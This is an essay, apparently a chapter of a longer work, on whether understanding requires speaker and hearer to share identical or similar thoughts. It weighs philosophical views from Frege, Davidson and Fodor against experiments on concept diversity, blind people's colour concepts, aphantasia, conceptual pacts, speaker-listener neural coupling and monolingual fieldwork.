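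Defenders of similarity have to say which respects matter and how much similarity is enough, because any two thoughts are alike in some way. Onofri adapts a case from Loar that shows similarity can't be all that matters. Paul knows exactly what the English word "arthritis" means. In France he learns the word "arthrite" without realising that it names the same disease, and comes to think that arthrite can affect the thigh. He then tells a French-speaking doctor that he has "arthrite" in his ankles, and the doctor agrees. The doctor's concept is more like the one Paul associates with the English word. But in this conversation Paul is using the concept he associates with the French word, so that is the one that has to connect with the doctor's.

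Fodor's more basic objection is that similar concepts presuppose identical ones. Suppose Anna's concept of a dog is similar to Ben's because they both believe that dogs bark. To share that belief, they must have the same concept of barking. If their concepts of barking are only similar, that similarity also has to be explained, and the same problem arises.

Lalumera answers that a concept isn't made up entirely of other concepts, but may also include the remembered look of a dog or the sound of a bark, and these can be alike without any further beliefs. This stops the regress, but it makes communication depend on similar experiences. If Anna and Ben saw red and green the opposite way round, their remembered tomatoes would look very different, yet Ben would still pass her the red cup if she asked for it.

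It seems better to look outside Anna's and Ben's heads for what is identical. Their standards for "heavy" are similar because they sort nearly all the same boxes in the same way, and this requires only that the boxes be the same. This approach is less help with a word like "unicorn", which applies to nothing. There the defender of similarity has to rely on people's beliefs and images instead.

### Thoughts about the same thing

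Alexander Sandgren requires only that speaker and hearer have thoughts *about* the same thing, so he doesn't need to compare the contents of those thoughts. In his view, a person's thoughts guide her own reasoning, so their content varies with everything she gets wrong, whereas people who differ must be able to communicate with the same words. Each person has some idea of what would make another belief be about the same thing as her own. Suppose John and Mary are both looking at a puppy, and John thinks it looks like Frege while Mary thinks it looks like Russell. John would count her belief as being about the same thing as his because it also comes from looking at that puppy. Meeting one such condition is enough for the two beliefs to be about the same thing.

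Simpson objects that Sandgren's account is too easy to satisfy. Simpson imagines a Spinoza who believes that everything is identical with God, so that by his standards all beliefs are about the same thing. He says that cats are wonderful, and Norm mishears him and comes to believe that caps are beautiful. Sandgren's account would count this as communication. Sandgren could require the beliefs to match by both men's standards. Simpson assumes that they still would, but this is doubtful, since Norm wouldn't accept that a belief about cats was about caps. The stockbroker case is a better objection, because Smith and Jones do have beliefs about the same man, and Jones would agree that they did if he knew who was on the screen.

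Simpson also thinks that Sandgren's account is either circular or leads to an infinite regress. If what a belief is about depends on the person's beliefs about that belief, then something must also determine what those further beliefs are about.

Simpson keeps the idea of matching conditions but uses it to measure similarity of content, so that the more conditions two people share, the more similar their thoughts are. Suppose Anna uses "arm" to include the hand, while Ben uses it only for the part down to the wrist. If she tells him that her arm was in a cast for two weeks, he may wrongly picture her hand as free. But they both think of an arm as something that begins at the shoulder and bends at the elbow, and that is enough for most conversations about arms. Simpson calls this *triangulation*, although it concerns people's beliefs about their own beliefs, whereas Davidson's version starts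 from two creatures' reactions to a common cause.

Simpson admits that somebody still has to say which conditions matter in a given conversation. The proposal is also vulnerable to Fodor's objection, because people can share conditions only if some of their beliefs have the same content.

Valente and Onofri are most sympathetic to the idea that a hearer needs to *know* what the speaker is talking about. Peter knows this at both the concert and the rally, though he doesn't know that the speaker is talking about the same man each time. Jones doesn't know what the speaker is talking about. Valente adds that two people can have different concepts that are guaranteed to apply to the same things. For example, someone who doesn't know what a megabyte is can still use the word for whatever experts call a megabyte.

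| What the hearer needs | Peter and Petra | Smith and Jones | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker's own thought, as Frege would count thoughts | Contradiction | No understanding | "I", and bottles seen from two sides |
| A similar thought | Understanding | Depends on which similarities count | How similar, and in what respects |
| A thought about the same thing | Understanding | Understanding, which is wrong | Doesn't exclude lucky guesses |
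| Knowledge of what the speaker is talking about | Understanding | No understanding | Doesn't say how alike their uses of "green" must be |

The last two difficulties in the table suggest combining similarity with knowledge. Ben has to know which box Anna means, and his standard for "heavy" has to be close enough to hers for what they are doing. If he is going to lift the box, a small difference between their standards won't matter, but a freight company that charges extra for heavy boxes should state a weight in kilograms.

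### In defence of shared content

Sarah Sawyer defends the older view in a 2025 essay. She finds it natural to say that communication succeeds when the hearer understands the same content the speaker expresses, and that sharing content also explains agreement and disagreement. Her defence relies on externalism, which allows people to understand a subject very differently and still share thoughts about it. If one person thinks graffiti is art and another thinks it isn't, they can still be disagreeing about the same thing.

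This is a good answer to anyone who infers a difference in content from a difference in opinion. But it doesn't help much with "heavy", as Abreu Zavaleta points out. A community may settle what each possible thought about the box is about, but not which of the many nearly identical thoughts Anna and Ben each have. Sawyer could allow that the shared content is sometimes only approximate, but then she would be close to Pagin's view.

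### What Davidson's holism allows

Davidson's *holism*, his view that beliefs get their content from their place among other beliefs, can seem to rule out shared thoughts. Simpson quotes his remark that "a belief is identified by its location in a pattern of beliefs", and no two people have exactly the same pattern. If any difference in the pattern changed the content of every belief in it, Anna and Ben could never share a belief, and Ben would lose all his old beliefs whenever he learned something new.

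Ludwig (1993), in *Is Content Holism Incoherent?*, examines the extreme view that the content of each of a person's thoughts depends on the content of every other, so two people who share one thought must share them all. Ludwig argues that the view contradicts itself, and doubts that anyone, including Davidson, has seriously held it. Davidson does say that an interpreter must judge her theory of a speaker as a whole, but Ludwig points out that this is a fact about evidence and would be equally true of a theory about comets.

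Davidson needs only the weaker view that having a thought requires having some related thoughts, though not the same ones for everyone. Two people can then share a belief while differing in many related thoughts. Their beliefs can also be close but not identical, as Davidson thought his and Arthur's beliefs about Carl's arthritis were.

Davidson can't accept Fodor's claim that a person could have a concept no matter what else she believed. He also can't separate what a belief is about from its content, as Sandgren does, because he thinks the pattern of beliefs settles both.

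He has less trouble with Peter. Someone interpreting Peter would find that he uses "Paderewski" as two names, and would write a rule for each, with both names referring to Paderewski. Whichever name Peter hears when Petra speaks, he takes her sentence to be true if and only if Paderewski has musical talent, as she intends. Jones also arrives at the right truth condition, but Smith meant him to take "he" as referring to the man on the screen, and Jones didn't.

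## Experiments on people who differ inside

Philosophers can imagine two people who differ inside, as Locke did when he supposed that violets look to one man as marigolds look to another. But psychologists and linguists have to find people who differ in what they associate with words or in what they have experienced, and then test how well they understand one another.

### How alike people's concepts are

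In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to count how many versions of a common concept people have. They recruited 1,799 people online and gave each one a target, either an animal such as a finch or an American politician such as Richard Nixon. Someone given "finch" saw 36 pairs of other animals, such as a whale and a penguin, and chose the one in each pair that was more similar to a finch. Every pair came up twice, and people gave the same answer both times in 88 per cent of cases, so they weren't just guessing.

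A statistical model then grouped people who had answered alike. It favoured a small number of groups and allowed for inconsistent answers, so that careless slips alone wouldn't create new groups. With roughly ninety people for each word, it produced 5 to 13 groups for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians. The chance that two people picked at random were in the same group was 14 to 70 per cent for the animals and 13 to 33 per cent for the politicians.

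In a second experiment, 1,000 other people answered yes-or-no questions such as "Is a finch smart?", and the model found similar numbers of groups. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

Marti and colleagues conclude that most of the people someone meets don't share her concept of, say, a penguin. That conclusion depends on what a concept is. If Anna thinks a penguin is more like a chicken and Ben thinks it is more like a whale, they can still both pick out the penguins at a zoo, and Ben will understand Anna if she says one has escaped. Fodor would say that they have the same concept and different beliefs about penguins. Marti and colleagues also concede that people who disagree about whether seals are graceful may mean different things by "graceful". Fodor described this regress when he argued that similar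 concepts presuppose identical ones.

They report that agreement between different people averaged 50 per cent and was as low as 33 per cent for some words, but these figures are hard to interpret. They can't be the share of questions on which two people gave the same answer, because when a large group chooses between two options, pairs will match about half the time even if the group is evenly split.

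The first experiment also asked people how many others out of 100 would agree with each of their answers. When actual agreement was anywhere from almost zero to about 80 per cent, people guessed roughly two-thirds. Most people thought they were in the majority even when hardly anybody shared their answer. This is good evidence for Locke's remark that people assume, without checking, that their ideas match other people's.

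These differences may seldom disrupt conversation because they matter mostly in odd cases. Marti and colleagues cite the American linguist William Labov, who in 1973 showed people drawings of vessels of various heights and widths. People disagreed about where to draw the line between cups and bowls, but much less about typical cups than about unusual ones. *Avoiding Conflict* argues that speakers can coordinate without having the same concepts. It borrows the Italian philosopher Diego Marconi's distinction between knowing how a word connects with other words and knowing which things to apply it to. It also reports that some brain injuries damage one ability and spare the other. Marti's questions mostly tested the first ability, whereas a person who asks for a cup relies mainly on the second.

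### Where the arm ends

People also differ over what some common words apply to. The psychologist Asifa Majid and her colleagues gave people a line drawing of a human body and asked them to colour in the parts that various words name. In a 2010 chapter, Majid reported that half of the Dutch speakers coloured the hand as part of the arm.

Speakers of different languages differ more. *The human body in cognition, brain, and typology* (2004) describes the same task in seven languages. Jahai, a language of the Malay Peninsula, has separate words for the upper arm, the lower arm and the hand, while Lavukaleve, spoken in the Solomon Islands, has a single word for the arm, the hand and the leg. But Majid and Van Staden (2015) compared Dutch, Japanese and Indonesian in *Can nomenclature for the body be explained by embodiment theories?* and concluded that a shared sense of how the body is put together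 limits what such words can mean, without determining it.

A coloured drawing doesn't show how someone would use the word in conversation. A Dutch speaker who coloured the hand as part of the arm might still say that she had hurt her hand and not her arm. Some linguists would say that her word has two meanings and the drawing showed only one. The result still shows that two people can grow up with the same language and use an everyday word all their lives without noticing that they draw its boundary in different places. If Anna says "My arm hurts" and Ben takes hold of her sore hand instead of her sleeve, he will learn from her wince that she counts the hand as part of the arm.

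### Colour words without sight

Locke thought that nobody could explain light or colour to a person born blind. He told of a blind man who, after much thought, announced that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. Marina Bedny, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, has tested Locke's view with her colleagues. The National Eye Institute (2021) quotes her describing it as the idea that a blind person could learn that marigolds are "yellow" but would miss any deeper understanding.

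In a 2019 study, Bedny, Judy Kim and a colleague asked 20 blind and 20 sighted adults about the appearance of animals. Inverse reports that the tasks included ordering animals by size and height and sorting them by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups largely agreed about everything except colour, though there were small differences elsewhere. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, both groups judged elephants and rhinos larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted group judged bears larger than cows.

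Kim and her colleagues suggest that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is, rather than remembering what sighted people have told them. For example, if bats are mammals that fly, they probably have fur and a shape like a bird's. If blind people relied mainly on what they had been told, we would expect them to agree with sighted people most about colour, because it is the easiest feature for sighted people to put into words. But the two groups disagreed about colour more than any other feature.

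In 2021 the researchers asked blind and sighted people about colour. Blind people were less likely to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red. But both groups expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to be the same colour, and did not expect this of two cars. The two groups also gave similar explanations, for example that a stop sign's colour helps it do its job, and made similar predictions about objects they had never heard of. Barratt, who summarised the study for the British Psychological Society, says that people born blind almost certainly get this knowledge from language.

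This is strong evidence against Locke's claim that blind people can learn only isolated facts about colour. They can reason with colour words, explain why things have the colours they do, and follow what sighted people say about colour. But they can't sort red cups from green ones by looking, so they can't use "red" in all the ordinary ways without asking someone else. Blind people may also use their knowledge of colour less often than sighted people do. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* mentions a study in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't use colour to sort them into groups.

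Language conveys even associations that seem to depend on seeing. Sighted people tend to judge that red is heavier than yellow. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from an early age made the same judgment, but less strongly. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* found that people who confuse red and green connect colours with emotions in much the same way as everyone else, whether they see patches of colour or only read the names.

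Brain scans suggest that blind and sighted people may make the same judgements in different ways. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes an experiment in which people judged how similar pairs of colour words were. Activity reflected the similarity of the colours in a region of the visual cortex in sighted people, but in regions associated with language in blind people. The difference doesn't extend to all words for things people see. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* compared blind and sighted people as they thought about animals and words such as "flash" and "sparkle", and found no especially large differences anywhere in the cortex.

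The experiment with colour words comes closest to a real case in which people agree in judgement and differ in what happens inside them. But we can't tell what code a brain region uses from its location, so Fodor could say that blind and sighted people have the same inner symbol for red in different parts of the brain.

### A word for pain, without pain

Wittgenstein left open whether somebody who had never felt pain could understand the word "pain". In 2006 the neurologist Nicolas Danziger and his colleagues tested twelve of the few people born unable to feel physical pain. When these patients saw the faces of people in pain, they judged the amount of pain about as well as other people did. But when they read descriptions of painful situations, they rated the pain lower than other people did, and their ratings varied more from one patient to the next.

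If Ben had this condition, he would probably let go of Anna's sleeve when she winced. If she described her fall over the telephone, he might not realise how bad it had been, though he would still know that her arm hurt. The study had only twelve patients, and it measured how much pain people attributed to others, not whether they knew what the word "pain" means. But it suggests that a similar experience helps a listener judge from words alone how much something hurts, though understanding that it hurts requires much less.

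### Readers who picture nothing

If understanding a word meant having the right picture in mind, people who can't form mental pictures would understand very little. In 1880 the English scientist Francis Galton asked people to describe their breakfast table as they saw it in their mind's eye. Many of the scientists among them said they had no such images and had taken "mind's eye" for a figure of speech. Later researchers doubted that scientists are unusual in this respect. In 2015 the neurologist Adam Zeman and two colleagues studied people who had never been able to picture anything and named the condition *aphantasia*. Estimates vary with the test, but about one person in a hundred seems to have no visual imagery at all.

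People with aphantasia hold jobs, read novels and follow directions, and many discover only as adults that other people mean "picturing something" literally. Laura Speed and her colleagues compared people with and without aphantasia as they read a short story. Those with aphantasia felt less absorbed in the story and less sympathy for its characters, but they liked it as much as the other readers did.

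People with aphantasia seem to lack mental images, as they report, rather than having images and describing them differently. Rebecca Keogh and Joel Pearson tested this with a method that doesn't rely on people's descriptions. When each eye sees a different coloured pattern, a person usually perceives only one pattern at a time, and most people are more likely to perceive the one they have just imagined. People with aphantasia showed hardly any such effect.

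Aphantasia is good evidence against the view that words work by calling up mental pictures, which is how Locke is most naturally read. It isn't evidence against Fodor's view, because his inner sentences aren't images. It also shows how long a difference can go unnoticed, since people who pictured things and people who didn't had both been saying "I can just see it" for years. They were reporting different things, but still understood each other's stories.

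### Matching colours without their names

The inverted spectrum is the idea that red could look to Anna the way green looks to Ben. Nobody can compare the two experiences directly, but researchers can compare how each person's colours relate to one another.

Suppose two maps show the same unevenly spaced towns, but one gives their names and the other shows only dots. There is just one way to match the dots to the names so that all the distances agree. Researchers can do the same with colours. They ask people how similar pairs of colours look, and treat similar colours as close together. A computer then looks for the best match between two sets of ratings without using the colours' labels.

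In "Is My 'Red' Your 'Red'?", researchers in Japan and Australia used this method on ratings of 93 colours. When they compared the pooled ratings of two large groups of people with typical colour vision, the method matched red with red and green with green. It failed to match the colours when they compared people with typical colour vision to people with colour blindness. A related paper, "Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures of humans and large language models", gives a matching rate of 7.53 per cent for that comparison, or seven colours out of 93. The two groups' ratings still had a fairly high correlation of 0.57, so the matching method picks up differences that the usual comparison by correlation misses.

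This makes one version of the inverted spectrum unlikely. If the colours were arranged symmetrically, Anna and Ben could have red and green swapped and still give the same ratings. The computer would then have two equally good ways of matching their colours, and for people with typical colour vision it found the ordinary one. But the result applies to averages, so an unusual individual might still have swapped colours. The argument also depends on people's ratings reflecting how the colours look to them.

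The method couldn't detect a more thorough difference, in which Ben's colours all had qualities unlike any of Anna's but were related to one another in the same way. The same paper found that ratings given by GPT-4, a language model, correspond in structure to those of people with typical colour vision. Few people would take this to show that red looks the same to GPT-4 as it does to them, or that it looks like anything to GPT-4 at all. So a match in structure doesn't establish a match in experience, though it does help explain why people who see colours at all can compare them in conversation.

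### Settling on a name

People who differ inside can also work out in conversation what to call something. In 1986 the American psychologists Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs published an experiment with eight pairs of students. The two students in each pair sat with a screen between them and had the same twelve cards, which showed abstract figures that looked vaguely like people. One student, the director, had to describe the figures so that the other, the matcher, could put his cards in the same order. They did this six times, with the cards in a new order each time.

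At first the directors needed about 41 words for each figure, but by the sixth round about eight were enough. One director first said that a figure looked like a person ice skating, except with two arms sticking out in front, and ended up calling it "the ice skater". The matchers asked questions, offered their own descriptions, and said when they had understood. In a much larger experiment of the same kind, published in 2020, Robert Hawkins and his colleagues found that each pair settled on short names and kept to them, but the names varied greatly between pairs.

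Susan Brennan and Clark showed in 1996 that people may keep using such a name after they no longer need it. Their pairs sorted cards with pictures of everyday objects. When several cards showed shoes, the director needed a specific name for one of them, such as "the pennyloafer". When later sets contained only one shoe, "the shoe" would have been enough, but directors often went on saying "the pennyloafer". They did this more if they had used the name many times, and more with the same partner than with a new one. Brennan and Clark call this a *conceptual pact*, a temporary agreement between two people about how to think of an object.

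These names are a good real-life example of Davidson's passing theories. Nobody learned in advance that "the ice skater" applied to that figure, and it doesn't apply outside the experiment. But the students relied on the ordinary meanings of "ice" and "skater", as Mrs Malaprop's visitor relied on the ordinary meaning of "epithet".

The experiments measured success only by whether the matcher placed the right card, so they don't show that the partners came to *see* the figures alike. A matcher might think a figure looked more like a ghost and still know which one his partner called the ice skater. To succeed, each partner needs to know which figure the other will pick out by the name.

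Taking part in a conversation also matters for understanding it. In 1989 Michael Schober and Clark had other people listen to conversations of this kind from the beginning and try to arrange the cards themselves. These eavesdroppers heard every word the matchers heard but placed fewer cards correctly. Matchers could stop the director until they understood, while the eavesdroppers had to rely on explanations that had satisfied someone else. Lazurca's eavesdropper Jane was in the same position, but without the advantage of knowing which figures were on the cards.

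### When two brains behave alike

The best evidence for the older picture, in which something in the speaker's mind arises again in the listener's, comes from brain scans. In *Speaker–listener neural coupling underlies successful communication*, Stephens, Silbert and Hasson (2010) scanned a woman's brain while she told an unrehearsed 15-minute story from her time in high school. They then scanned 11 people listening to the recording. They tried to predict the activity in each small area of a listener's brain from the speaker's activity in the same area, up to six seconds earlier or later.

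This worked in many areas, including those involved in hearing, language and understanding other people. In most of them the listener's activity followed the speaker's by one to three seconds. In some areas at the front of the brain, the listener's activity came before the speaker's, which Stephens and colleagues take as a sign that listeners were predicting what she would say.

In a further test, a Russian speaker told a story to people who knew no Russian, and the speaker's brain activity didn't predict the listeners'. In another, the first speaker told a second story, and her brain activity while telling it didn't predict that of people listening to her first story. So the match, which Stephens and colleagues call *coupling*, needs more than the sound of a voice or the general effort of talking and listening.

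After the scan, listeners wrote down everything they remembered, and six raters scored their accounts. Listeners whose brain activity matched the speaker's over a larger area tended to score higher. The correlation was 0.55, just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. For the areas where the listener's activity came before the speaker's, it was 0.75, which was significant. But with only 11 listeners, one person can make a large difference. When the researchers left out one unusual listener, the correlations rose to 0.76 and 0.93.

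Others have since found coupling by different methods. *Measuring speaker–listener neural coupling with functional near infrared spectroscopy* used light to track blood flow near the surface of the brain, and again found coupling that disappeared when listeners heard a language they didn't know. Kuhlen, Allefeld and Haynes (2012), in *Content-specific coordination of listeners' to speakers' EEG during communication*, recorded electrical activity at the scalp from 12 speakers and 12 listeners. Each listener watched superimposed videos of two speakers and attended to only one speaker. The listeners all saw and heard the same thing, but each listener's brain activity followed that of the speaker she attended to.

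*A shared linguistic space for transmitting our thoughts from brain to brain*, a later preprint from 2023, measured the match more precisely, word by word in natural conversation. Activity in the area that controls a speaker's mouth was strongly coupled with activity in the areas a listener uses for hearing and language. So some of the coupling is between different parts of the two brains. If Anna's plan to say a word goes with Ben's recognition of it, their brains are coordinated without being in the same state.

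### A condition of understanding, or its result

Stephens and colleagues think that coupling is a mechanism by which brains convey information. But their results would look much the same if coupling were only a by-product of understanding, since the speaker and the listeners who followed her story were thinking about the same events, and that could make their brain activity similar. The Russian test shows that coupling depends on understanding, but it does not show that listeners need coupling in order to understand.

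Another of their findings supports the second explanation. The listeners' brain activity also matched *one another's* in many of the same areas. Hearing the same story was enough to produce this match, since the listeners never spoke to each other and none of them needed to match another listener to understand the story.

The fullest attempt to study how a match arises uses a game without words, which Stolk, Verhagen and Toni describe in *Conceptual Alignment*. Two players each move a shape around a grid on a screen. Only one player, the communicator, knows where both shapes should end up, and he can tell the other player only by moving his own shape. He might move it to the square where the other player's triangle belongs, pause, and wiggle it to show which way the triangle should point. The same movement meant different things to different pairs. Some pairs used the number of wiggles to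 indicate how far to turn the triangle, while others showed the direction by how the communicator left the square.

Stolk, Noordzij and colleagues (2014), in *Cerebral coherence between communicators marks the emergence of meaning*, scanned both players simultaneously during the game. Some problems were new to the pair, and others they had learned to solve together beforehand. On new problems, activity in an area of the right temporal lobe rose and fell together in the two partners. This did not happen when the researchers compared players from different games, so the match came from the partners' shared history and not just from doing the same task.

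The partners still understood each other on problems they already knew how to solve, but this matching disappeared. That is a good reason to doubt that two people's brains must be synchronized whenever they understand each other. Stolk and his colleagues think the matching appears when partners have to adjust to each other, and they reject accounts that treat synchrony as the basic mechanism of understanding.

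They do think that understanding requires *conceptual alignment*, but they define this as people's mental representations being "sufficiently compatible" despite their different experience. In their example, two people can refer to the same coffee cup although they see it from different sides. This is much weaker than having the same inner representation, and Heck's two people with a bottle would satisfy it. The absence of a match on the familiar problems also doesn't prove that the players' representations differed. Two people may both be using something they learned earlier, in the same way, without any changes in activity that could rise and fall together.

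Some brain areas do seem to be necessary for the game. Stolk and his colleagues report that magnetic stimulation of one area on the right side of the brain made people worse at using their recent history with a partner to interpret movements. This shows that a listener needs a working mechanism in his own head, which nobody in the dispute denies, but not that the mechanism has to match the speaker's.

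Other evidence suggests that talking itself makes people's brains respond more alike. In *Having a chat and then watching a movie*, pairs of people watched a film together, had a conversation unrelated to the films, and then watched a new film. Activity in an area near the back of the right side of the brain was more alike in partners after the conversation than before, and the increase was greater than in pairs of people who had each talked to somebody else.

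Researchers could test this more directly by changing how well two brains match and seeing whether understanding changes too. In 2021, Yafeng Pan and his colleagues came close to this by applying weak electric currents to the heads of teachers and pupils during singing lessons. When the currents rose and fell together six times a second, pupils learned the song better than when the currents were out of step. The teachers and pupils also moved together more, which may partly explain the improvement. This is evidence that being in step can *help* one person learn from another. But singing in tune isn't the same as understanding a sentence, and the pupils with out-of-step currents learned too.

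On present evidence, the match between speaker and listener seems to be mainly a result of understanding, though it may also make further understanding easier. Davidson could accept this, since he expected some mechanism to underlie an interpreter's ability and denied only that a theory of meaning had to describe it.

### Starting with no common language

Linguists sometimes have to learn a language from speakers with whom they share no language, and this is the closest real case to Davidson's radical interpretation. The American linguist Kenneth Pike turned it into a stage performance. Pike (1996) recalls in *On Planning for a Monolingual Demonstration* that this began in 1936, when a student asked what he would do if he couldn't use translation. She spoke Dutch, so he showed her by starting to learn it from her.

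Thomas (2020), in *The monolingual approach in American linguistic fieldwork*, describes a demonstration that Pike recorded for television in 1977:

1. Pike greets the speaker in Mixtec, a Mexican language that the speaker doesn't know, and writes down the reply as a greeting.
2. He holds up an object from a table of leaves, sticks, stones and fruit, repeats what the speaker says, and writes it down with a guess at its meaning.
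3. He goes on to numbers and colours, and to phrases in which one word describes or says who owns another.
4. He acts out events, such as hitting someone or dropping a stick, to get verbs and then whole sentences.
5. After about twenty minutes, he explains to the audience what he has worked out about the sounds and grammar. Only then does the speaker check the guesses in English and reveal that the language is Javanese.

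The linguist Daniel Everett later gave similar demonstrations, in which he spoke Pirahã, a language of the Brazilian Amazon, to speakers of Nepali and Hmong. In *Monolingual field research* (2012), Everett recommends working this way whenever a linguist can, even if an interpreter is available. According to Thomas, Everett estimates that it adds six months to a stay in the field.

Pike's difficulties differed from those of Quine's linguist, who worried that "gavagai" might apply to undetached rabbit parts. When Pike showed one speaker a stick, the speaker replied that it was something you kill birds with, and Pike needed an hour to get past such answers to the first simple words. He acted out walking to get "You are walking" and then "He is walking", but the second reply meant "He is a good man, isn't he?" One woman answered his greeting in Mandarin, named household objects in her home language,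 and used a trade language for things from the market, and Pike took it all for a single language.

In Australia, a speaker said nothing for about seven minutes in front of an audience of 1,200. Pike later learned that a man arriving in a village there first had to find out who he was related to, because talking to the wrong women would count as incest.

In each case the speaker behaved reasonably, and Pike had misjudged what the speaker was trying to do. He discovered these mistakes because the answers didn't fit what came next, or because somebody explained them later. By contrast, confusing rabbits with rabbit parts is a mistake that would never come to light.

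Thomas criticises the demonstrations for assuming that the other language has a word for each thing the linguist has in mind. Everett ran into this problem when he repeatedly failed to get the Pirahã words for "left" and "right". Then, walking in the jungle, he heard one man tell another to turn upriver, although no river was in sight. He realised that the Pirahã give directions by fixed points in the landscape, not by the sides of a person's body.

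The demonstrations depend on the linguist and speaker being alike in many ways. The speaker has to look at what Pike holds up, take the gesture as a question, and notice that two leaves differ in size or number. Both have to see a mimed fall as a fall. Thomas points out that Pike gestured constantly and assumed that speakers would read his gestures correctly. Pike himself explained his success by saying that "mankind is one".

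In 1915 the linguist Edward Sapir worked with Ishi, the last speaker of Southern Yana, who knew very little English. Sapir had little success with most of the language, but he got the words for relatives by laying out paper clips on a table as a family tree, with one colour for men and another for women. This worked because both men knew what a family was and Ishi could see a row of paper clips as a family.

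Field linguists' success is good evidence that people can learn to understand each other without a common language or access to one another's inner states, though it isn't quite the proof Davidson needed. The speakers wanted to be understood and made allowances, whereas Kurt was just going about his business. As Fodor and Lepore pointed out, the linguists knew a great deal about how languages tend to work. They may also have been unusually gifted. Language Log's *Language learning in the field* asks whether only a few talented people could do what Pike did, and cites an account of a demonstration that fell short of his reputation.

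The success of Pike's demonstrations also can't show which kind of likeness matters, because every speaker he worked with was human. Linguists and speakers share gestures, ways of sorting leaves and an interest in other people. An observer can see all of these, and Davidson's principle of correspondence requires nothing more. But linguists and speakers also have the same kind of brain, and Fodor would say this is why they sort leaves and read gestures alike.
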